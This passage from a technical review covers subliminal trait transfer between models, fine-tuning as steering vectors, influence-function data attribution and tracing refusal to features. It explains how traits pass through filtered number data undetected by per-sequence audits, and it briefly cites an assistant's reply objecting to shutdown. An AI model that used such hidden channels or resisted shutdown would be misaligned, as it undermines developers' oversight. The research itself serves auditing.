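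Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result from the kernel formula for one training step. In their simplest case, the teacher takes one step on an input $x_o$, and the student takes one step to copy the teacher's output on an unrelated input $x_u$. The student's logits on $x_o$ then change by

$$\Delta u(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, K K^\top G(x_o)$$

where $K$ is the kernel between the two inputs, $G(x_o)$ is the teacher's prediction gap, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the two learning rates. The kernel appears twice because the teacher's step on $x_o$ first alters its output on $x_u$, and the student's step on $x_u$ then alters the student's output on $x_o$. A matrix of the form $KK^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the second effect cannot reverse the lesson.

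The theorem guarantees the direction of the step, but the effect may be tiny, and later steps start from different weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the process through about 300 steps in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and copied three extra outputs that did not correspond to any digit. It still learned to recognise digits with 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

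At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The cosine between them averaged just 0.0075 and was positive in 78 per cent of steps. When they removed the shared component from every step, the student copied the teacher just as well but recognised digits no better than chance. The whole effect had come from the accumulation of a bias that is almost undetectable in one step. Someone auditing each number sequence separately could likewise find nothing alarming.

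Whether a student learns a teacher's confusion also depends on which outputs it copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse two kinds of clothing, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. In small convolutional networks, the students learned essentially none of the confusion, because the change in the teacher's weights barely affected its digit outputs. In the theorem's terms, $J\Delta\theta$ had almost no component related to clothing.

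### How numbers carry a preference

The theorem does not explain what the student has learned. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that it is mostly a single steering vector. They measured how the trait prompt shifts the original model's activations, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{ref}}(\text{trait}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

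$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

Here "trait" and "neutral" are the system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. During training, the student's shift became steadily more similar to the teacher's. In a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

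They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of the trait prompt, students did acquire it. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning. When they replaced the student's activation along that vector with the original model's, more than half of the effect disappeared, so the rest must lie elsewhere.

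In this account, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also alters its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. Filtering the data removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered numbers. The student can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Another model would represent cats differently, so its numbers would change in other ways, which could explain why the trait rarely passes between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation that treats the teacher as essentially a random network. In that explanation, the teacher and student must share the arbitrary structure that connects a preference to particular numbers, and shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

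Steering can also help predict which preferences a student will acquire. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well steering could make the original model prefer each animal and, separately, whether a student acquired that preference. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75, and preferences for the four animals that steering never produced did not transfer. A developer could run the steering test before training a student, but it predicts the effect of a whole dataset, not of any one sequence in it.

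Some sequences probably contribute much more than others. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to rare "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. A sequence without such a token might contribute almost nothing. The effect can also spread to related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that favoured one colour also made students favour similar colours, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own favourite.

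Trait transfer is fragile in language models. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss but did not acquire the trait. A small fraction of the LoRA weights had such large gradients that they dominated the updates, whereas Adam's rescaling preserved the weak signal. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets no minimum size for the effect. The trait also did not transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

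Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and depended heavily on context. One student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. With that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers to questions about favourite animals, up from 9 per cent before training. Without the prompt, it did so in 13 per cent. In students whose teachers preferred cats or eagles, applying the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt still produced most of the effect.

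So the student's vector may be simple, but the context determines whether the student uses it. Minder and colleagues could still detect a cat trace using ordinary web text, perhaps because a weak shift remains in other contexts and is detectable only when amplified. The claim that the phenomenon depends on LoRA is based on experiments with open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the phenomenon in GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI does not publish.

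### What steering can and cannot reproduce

Ordinary fine-tuning can also amount to steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as such. The model could then describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. They recorded what a single-layer LoRA adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these additions lay along the same line. For the safe model, the direction decoded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

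They also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, and these generalised as well or better on three of the four tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to models trained on insecure code. Dunefsky and Cohan have shown that even one example can be enough to train a steering vector. But when Wang and colleagues trained such vectors with different seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. As with the single-adapter model, quite different vectors can have the same effect, so a vector is a poor way to identify the data that produced it.

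A single training step on the landlord pair acts like a fixed steering vector only across inputs whose activations match the pair's about equally well. If legal questions match much better than recipes do, no fixed vector added to the input of a weight matrix can reproduce the step's effect on both.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with steering for a whole MLP layer of the kind used in current models, which has three weight matrices. For small changes, steering the layer's input and changing its weights have effects of the same form, except that fine-tuning the last matrix adds a term that steering the input lacks, $\Delta W_d\, m$, where $m$ is the activation entering that matrix. The researchers therefore steer the residual stream after each block (attention and MLP together), adding a vector that depends on the activation.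 On average, this came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. This supports the idea that small changes suffice, but the adapters are more flexible than one fixed vector.

Even this flexible kind of steering cannot express everything. In a simplified block, the output is $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $F(x)$ the MLP's inner features. With $F$ held fixed, fine-tuning and linear steering give

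$$x + (W_2 + \delta W)F(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I + S)\big(x + W_2F(x)\big)$$

Suppose a block computes $x + \max(0, x)$ in one dimension, which equals $x$ for negative inputs and $2x$ for positive ones, and the goal is $2x$ everywhere. Fine-tuning can change only the weight on the second term, which is zero for negative inputs, so it has no effect on them. Steering transforms both terms together, so doubling the output for negative inputs also raises it to $4x$ for positive ones. Reaching the goal requires combining the two methods. Adila and colleagues found that training both together often outperformed either one alone.

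A fixed vector can still affect some prompts more than others, because of how later layers process it. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector on a task in which the model should take risks only if a trigger appears in the prompt. The model behaved correctly with and without the trigger, even though they added the vector to every prompt. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token's attention picks up from the prompt, so it affects behavior only when the trigger is there. A fixed vector from the landlord pair could similarly affect legal questions but not recipes, if later layers already distinguish between them.

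In mathematics too, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors achieved most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and that LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. This fits the evidence that training on one maths problem mainly elicits existing skills, but it is weaker support than it looks because the paper assumes, rather than shows, that a steering vector can only amplify what a model already contains.

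### A few directions or many features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found much wider changes. He trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks, including logical inference, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, so the model appeared almost unchanged. He then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. For the inference task, the similarity between the two sets of feature activations was only 0.557 at layer 22 of 26. Some of the affected features seemed unrelated to the task.

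Chopra also subtracted the average shift, which a constant steering vector could reproduce, and examined what was left. At layer 7, a single direction explained between 68 and 89 per cent of the remaining variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction he singled out explained only 17 to 33 per cent. A change that is simple in the early layers seems to spread across more directions in the later ones.

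These feature scores may exaggerate the change. Each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small movement in the activations can turn many features on or off without much effect on behaviour. The scores still give a rough idea of how quickly the features change during fine-tuning. On the inference task, the first 400 examples lowered the similarity at layer 22 from 1 to 0.740, and the next 1,600 lowered it by a further 0.183. On average, each early example changed the features several times as much as a later one. On a tool-use task, 50 examples lowered this similarity to 0.873.

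Fine-tuning could alter many features without creating new ones. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions. Autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations almost as well as the base models' own, even at tokens where the two differed substantially. At those tokens, the two versions shared 10 to 50 per cent of their active features. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift. Drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other work has found features that seem to exist only after fine-tuning, such as ones for apologies and tool use.

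Their case study was refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model and used them to approximate the model's refusal direction. With 64 features, the approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but removing it lowered the share of safe responses from 100 to about 10 per cent. They needed at least 32 features to control refusal well. When they instead picked features by how strongly those features responded in the base model, removing 64 of them left about 70 per cent of responses safe. Only five features appeared in both lists.

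"One direction" and "dozens of features" can describe the same change, since a direction is a weighted sum of features. The disagreement is about how much else changes. Most evidence that fine-tuning changes only a few directions comes from narrow datasets and LoRA, which limits how many directions an update can have. Those experiments show that a few directions are enough to produce a behaviour, but they cannot show that unrestricted training on varied data changes only a few. Chopra's results suggest that it changes more.

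If the landlord pair makes the assistant slightly more inclined to refuse everything, a developer could in principle detect the effect by averaging over unrelated text. If it makes existing refusal features respond to legal questions, as Galichin and colleagues' account would suggest, the change would appear only when the model reads a legal question, so the developer would have to know which prompts to test.

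## Estimating an example's influence without retraining

Suppose the developer wants to know which of the 10,000 training pairs made the assistant decline the question about an employer who cuts someone's hours. Retraining without each pair in turn would take 10,000 runs for a single seed. An influence function estimates all 10,000 effects from one trained model. Statisticians developed influence functions for small models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to deep learning.

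### Giving one example slightly more importance

Calculus works with gradual changes, and deleting an example is an abrupt one. Koh and Liang therefore start by changing how much an example counts in the loss. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)$. If we add a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of the loss on one example $z$, the minimum moves to new weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

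$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon; z) = 0$$

At the old minimum, $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ was zero. After a small shift $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$, it is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. Dropping products of small quantities leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z) \approx 0$, so

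$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

The example already has a share of $1/n$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The chain rule then gives the change in the loss on a test item $z'$:

$$\ell(\hat\theta_{-z}; z') - \ell(\hat\theta; z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

To estimate the effect on the refusal rate instead, the developer would replace the test item's gradient with the gradient of that rate.

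The formula for a single training step also contains the two gradients, but not the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. The minimum moves only a little if an example pushes the weights in a direction where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply, and a long way if the loss is nearly flat in that direction. If the data contained forty other refusals of legal questions, the loss would be steeper in the direction that the landlord pair pushes the weights, so the formula would give the pair less influence.

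The Hessian correction can reverse a score's sign. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. Some of those training images turned out to be harmful once the Hessian was included.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ for every input. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ and the four training targets are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The best fit is their mean, 1. At that point the gradient for the last example is $1 - 4 = -3$, and the curvature is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the last example changes $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{4} \times (-3) = -0.75$, from 1 to 0.25. The actual new fit is 0, because the remaining targets are all 0.

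The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of all four examples, including the one we are removing. With only three left, the total curvature is lower, so the fit moves $\frac{4}{3}$ as far as predicted. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, faster than the effect of the removal, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 9,999 zeros and one 4, for example, the fit is 0.0004, the formula predicts 0.00000004 after the 4 is removed, and the true value is again 0.

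This error is negligible for one pair out of 10,000, but neural networks cause more serious problems. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. However, a language model has many equally good sets of weights, and training usually stops before reaching any minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction.

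Koh and Liang tested the formula by removing single examples. For a simple digit classifier with 55,000 training images, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 images with the highest estimated influence. This was an easier test than full retraining, because Koh and Liang removed each image and then continued training from the existing weights.

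They also used influence functions to find changes to training images that would cause errors. They retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, using 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Altering one training picture, too slightly for a person to notice, flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 test images. Retraining a single layer satisfies the formula's assumptions far better than fine-tuning a whole language model does.

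### Curvature for billions of weights

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a single 4,096 by 16,384 weight matrix, that is about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, so every method for language models has to approximate it.

Gradient similarity ignores the curvature and scores each example by the inner product of its gradient with the test item's. The score estimates how one more training step on the example would affect the test item. All 41 refusals of legal questions could therefore score high, even if removing just one of them would change almost nothing.

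Another approach builds up the product $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ through repeated small steps, without ever writing down the matrix. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, start from the trained model, slightly change one example's importance, and continue gradient descent for $T$ steps. The resulting shift in the weights is proportional to

$$\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - \eta H)^t\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

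With enough damping and a small enough learning rate, this sum approaches $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. In the one-weight model with $\eta = 0.5$, it multiplies the gradient by $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots$, which approaches 1, the correct value of $H^{-1}$. Traditional methods may need thousands of such steps for each test item.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided these steps and applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their method, EK-FAC, uses the fact that a weight matrix's gradient is a sum of outer products of error vectors $\delta$ and activations $h$. If the two vary independently, the curvature for that matrix splits into two much smaller matrices:

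$$H_W \approx \mathbb{E}[h h^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^\top]$$

For a 4,096 by 16,384 weight matrix, the two Kronecker factors have about 285 million entries in total, and a program can invert each factor separately. EK-FAC keeps the directions from this Kronecker-factored approximation and re-estimates the curvature along each one.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced a reply in which an assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Even so, a passage's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases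 appeared in the opposite order.

These results do not show what would happen if the passages were missing from the training data. Grosse and colleagues write that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks, so they checked EK-FAC against a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more and a penalty kept the model's weights and predictions close to their current values. They do not expect it to capture larger reorganisations during training. They also studied only the MLP layers of pretrained models. In a very small language model, leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, according to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025).

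Examining many behaviours also requires storing a gradient for every training example. Li and colleagues compress each gradient with random projections and keep only a low-rank approximation, often of rank one. They also limit the curvature correction to the directions in which the examples' gradients vary most. In one comparison, this cut the time to score 233,000 training examples against 1,000 test items from 211 seconds to 7. They used the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, so scoring data at this scale is now practical, though this doesn't show how accurate the scores are.

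### Differentiating through the whole run

All these methods use only the finished model. Training-trajectory methods also take into account how later batches alter an example's effect. The simplest, TracIn, adds up gradient similarities at several points in the run. A more exact approach, unrolled differentiation, follows an example's effect from step to step. Let $r_t$ be the first-order change in the weights at step $t$ that results from removing example $z$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write its development as

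$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, b_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature on the current batch of $B$ examples, and $b_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. Each appearance of the example adds to the change, which later batches then alter as in Wang, Song and colleagues' formula.

This calculation follows one example's effect on all the weights, so 10,000 pairs would take 10,000 calculations. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies the chain rule in the opposite direction, starting with the gradient of one measurement on the finished model and working backwards through the run. At every step, it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to that measurement. One backward pass gives the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to every example's importance. The method needs the weights and optimiser state from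 every step, but it recomputes most of them from a few saved copies.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the data, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the actual losses with the predictions. They scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one test, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on three public instruction sets and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 when they removed 1 per cent of the instruction data, while EK-FAC and TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients) did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions got worse as they removed more data, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

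MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in how much an example counts must not change the outcome abruptly. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand are enough to make the rest smooth, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of data from those early steps.

A backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The developer could therefore score all 10,000 pairs for the employment question with the compute of three to five fine-tuning runs, but scoring them for 500 questions would require the compute of 1,500 to 2,500 runs.

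*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by sharing passes between test questions. The scores form a table with one row per test question and one column per training example. MAGIC fills in one row per pass. A pass can also start from a weighted sum of several questions' gradients, and it then returns the same weighted sum of their rows. The method measures a limited number of these sums and uses them to estimate every row. Each sum also needs one extra forward calculation through the training run.

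They tested their two methods, SPELL and MAGE, on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, using 500 test questions and removing 1 per cent of the data. SPELL had an LDS of 0.39 with 50 backward passes, 0.55 with 100 and 0.995 with all 500. MAGE reproduced the table of scores more faithfully but had an LDS of only 0.43 with 100 passes, because the questions with the largest scores dominate the error that it minimises.

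Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes a method that does not need the test questions in advance. It repeats the training calculation with random combinations of changes to the examples' importance, and records higher derivatives as well as the first. Higher derivatives improve the prediction in the one-weight model, where the true fit after removing the last target is 0. The first derivative alone predicts 0.25, adding the second gives 0.0625, and adding the third gives 0.016.

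Gunn proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, an assumption he calls stability. However, each halving of the permitted error roughly quadruples both computing time and storage. He has checked the assumption only in a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

### When the target is a distribution of models

MAGIC's predictions apply to one seed. To estimate how an example changes the whole distribution of possible models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models with different seeds, calculate $r$ for each, and add it to that model's weights. The shifted models approximate those that training without the example would have produced. One can then compare the original and shifted models' averages, variances, or whole distributions.

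Influence functions reappear here as a limit. If training settles near a minimum, the change $r$ settles too. On average, each step adds $\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(z)$ to it, and the curvature takes away $\eta H r$. The two balance when

$$r = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$$

which is Koh and Liang's formula for removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for runs that end in a local minimum with a suitably shrinking learning rate. The loss may have many minima, and each finished model then has its own influence function. They obtain the same formula in a second way, by treating the finished models as samples from a distribution concentrated where the loss is lowest.

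The formula leaves out any part of $r$ that lies in perfectly flat directions, where there is no curvature to remove it. This hardly mattered in a small regression predicting concrete strength, where the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data and may stop well before this limit applies, which could be one reason EK-FAC did so poorly on Gemma-2B.

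The Bayesian influence function from Timaeus, a research organisation, samples many slightly altered versions of a model, all with a low loss, instead of using the inverse Hessian. If the losses on a training example and a test item tend to rise and fall together across these versions, the example gets a high score. In tests on subsets, the method was competitive with the leading approximations, particularly for small datasets, but the computation it needs grows faster with the amount of data than theirs does.

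### What "influential" examples contain

A developer given a list of high-scoring pairs will probably read them to look for a reason. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such lists contain the relevant material. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained a model on the same text without the sentences containing that pattern. They examined only the test items that the model trained on the full text got right and the other model got wrong. This difference is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the pattern.

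Each test item paired a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. With the best method, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern being tested in the "few cars" case. The figure was at most 51 per cent for question word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negation. It was at most 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself", although a simple keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time.

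Many of the other top sentences were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A low percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean the influence estimates are wrong, since the test checks what a sentence contains, not its effect on the model. In a separate study, Dai and colleagues found that removing influential sentences of this indirect kind reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

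The results for facts were weaker. In the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66 per cent mentioned only one part, and 22 per cent, including some of the same sentences, had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the common practice of rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

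K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Gradient similarity consistently did worst. All the models were small, and each had only one seed.

### Subsets and single examples

Most accuracy figures for these methods come from removing many examples at once. Ma and Nyarko tested their method on a small digit classifier. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the effects of removing subsets of images, but only 0.022 with the effects of removing single images. None of the existing methods they compared it with did better on either test.

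Noise could account for much of this gap. Suppose the effects of single examples are independent and additive, with a standard deviation of 1, and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. Even perfect scores would then have a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects of removing single examples. For random subsets of 146 examples, about 1 per cent of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the correlation would be 0.52. Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise write that leave-one-out testing "is not broken, just noisy". For this reason, *RL-IF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, tests 100 subsets of 4,096 samples each and averages over 32 runs per subset.

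So the scores may still be right even if they do poorly on single examples. Subset tests check only sums of scores, so a good result on them does not prove that the score for any particular example is right. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of examples add up, the correlation across random subsets equals the correlation across individual examples. *STRIDE* (2026) relies on the same assumption to work out individual scores from changes to subsets. Gunn warns that the assumption may hold well for random removals but fail for closely related examples. A random 1 per cent of the developer's 10,000 pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 41 refusals of legal questions, so a test on such subsets would rarely reveal how those refusals interact.

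Even if effects do add up, a correlation of 0.97 leaves errors about a quarter as large as the spread of the true effects. Grosse and colleagues found that a few sequences have far higher influence scores than most, so for an example with an average or small effect, an error of that size could exceed the effect itself and give the score the wrong sign. The landlord pair probably has an average or small effect, because it has forty near-substitutes.

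Testing MAGIC on single examples would take fairly little compute, because with the seed fixed, each removal needs only one extra training run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested only random subsets. A commenter on Timaeus's announcement suggested training about 1,000 small language models, each without one data point, and estimated the cost at roughly $1,000. Unless those runs shared a seed, one run per data point would mostly measure noise.

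## Tracing examples to features and circuits

The influence scores described so far estimate how an example changes an output, usually the loss on a test item. The same derivation works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. A developer could replace the loss with the strength of one attention head, or with an activation's projection onto a refusal direction, and rank the training pairs by their estimated effect on that quantity.

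### The texts that build an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan apply this idea to single components of a model. Their main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the head makes B more probable. Researchers think these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

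To measure how well a head does this job, they generate sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. Wherever the current token has appeared before, the right continuation is the token that followed it last time. The probe $f$ is the amount that the head's own output adds to that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot score well by memorising common phrases. The influence of a training sample $z$ on the head is then

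$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta)^\top\, H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} \ell(\theta; z)$$

This is the usual influence formula with the probe in place of the test loss. The gradients and Hessian are taken only with respect to $\theta_h$, the head's own weights, and EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian. A positive score means giving the sample more weight in training would strengthen the head.

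Restricting the weights also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and if a text improves only the earlier head, the method doesn't count the resulting benefit to the later one. Chen, Luo and Pan accept this because adding up influence along the whole path would mix the two effects.

They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form, using the original data order and seeds. In some runs they cancelled the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of those samples. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for heads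 that attend to the previous token.

Many of the top samples look like rubbish that someone cleaning the data might well delete, including XML tags, LaTeX, database rows and the string "Aczg" repeated over and over. To check that repetition was what mattered, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the smallest Pythia and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the head scores by about 10 to 16 per cent in all four model sizes.

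None of these samples was indispensable. The top 10 per cent accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, yet the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed or repeated these samples. Heads kept developing when the researchers cancelled a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. The repetitive texts therefore affect when an induction head forms but have little effect on whether it forms. An example can have a high influence score during training and a counterfactual effect near zero on the finished model. This might be true of the landlord pair, which has forty near-substitutes.

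In-context learning improved and worsened along with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders. Their experiments changed the data, not the heads, and repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context in other ways.

All of these experiments concern pretraining, and for the larger OLMo 2 models, the researchers calculated scores but did not retrain. Fine-tuning may need a different probe. If fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, as Galichin and colleagues found, the component will already be there, so the developer should measure how the model uses it.

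### A rule for refusal

For most behaviours, nobody knows which component to probe. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr avoid the problem by fitting a simple rule to the model's behaviour and measuring how each example changes the rule.

They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several thousand prompts and recorded 75 SAE features from one layer. They had chosen these features because their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt they also recorded the log-probability that the response would begin with "I can't". Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, then gives every feature a coefficient:

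$$W = U^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

$X$ holds the feature activations, $Y$ the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A positive coefficient means the rule predicts more refusal when the feature is active.

Next, they took one training step on a single fine-tuning pair and measured the changes in activations, $\Delta X$, and in refusal log-probabilities, $\Delta Y$, on the same prompts. To first order, the coefficients change by

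$$U^{-1}\Big[\Delta X^\top (Y - XW) + X^\top(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W)\Big]$$

Here $Y - XW$ is the part of $Y$ that the rule fails to predict. The terms with $\Delta X$ describe changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the term with $\Delta Y$ describes changes in how readily it refuses them. The researchers repeated this for 200 pairs, starting from the original weights each time. Half the pairs were refusals of harmful requests and half were ordinary helpful answers.

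One feature responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Its coefficient was −3.14, so the rule predicts more compliance when the feature is active. This reflects a real weakness, because the model refused only 32 per cent of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Both kinds of training pair changed the feature's activation about equally, but refusals moved its coefficient further towards refusal because they had a larger effect on $Y$.

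A single pair could affect many features. In one pair, the assistant refuses to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". A training step on this pair raised the coefficient of a feature for violent scenes by 0.298, as one would hope, but it also raised the coefficient of a feature for trivia and everyday productivity questions by 0.944. The researchers rank features by how unusual a shift is relative to other pairs' shifts, which puts violent scenes at the top of their list and everyday questions at the bottom. Ranking by raw size reverses that order. Raw size may matter more to a developer who worries that the landlord pair makes the assistant refuse recipes.

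The rule only roughly approximates the model's behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted refusal or compliance 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9 per cent against 50. In most of the fitted rules, the largest positive coefficient belongs to a feature for ordinary requests for information, although the model refuses less often when that feature is active. The researchers think this coefficient offsets the many negative ones. A feature's coefficient, or a change in it, may therefore not mean what the feature's label suggests.

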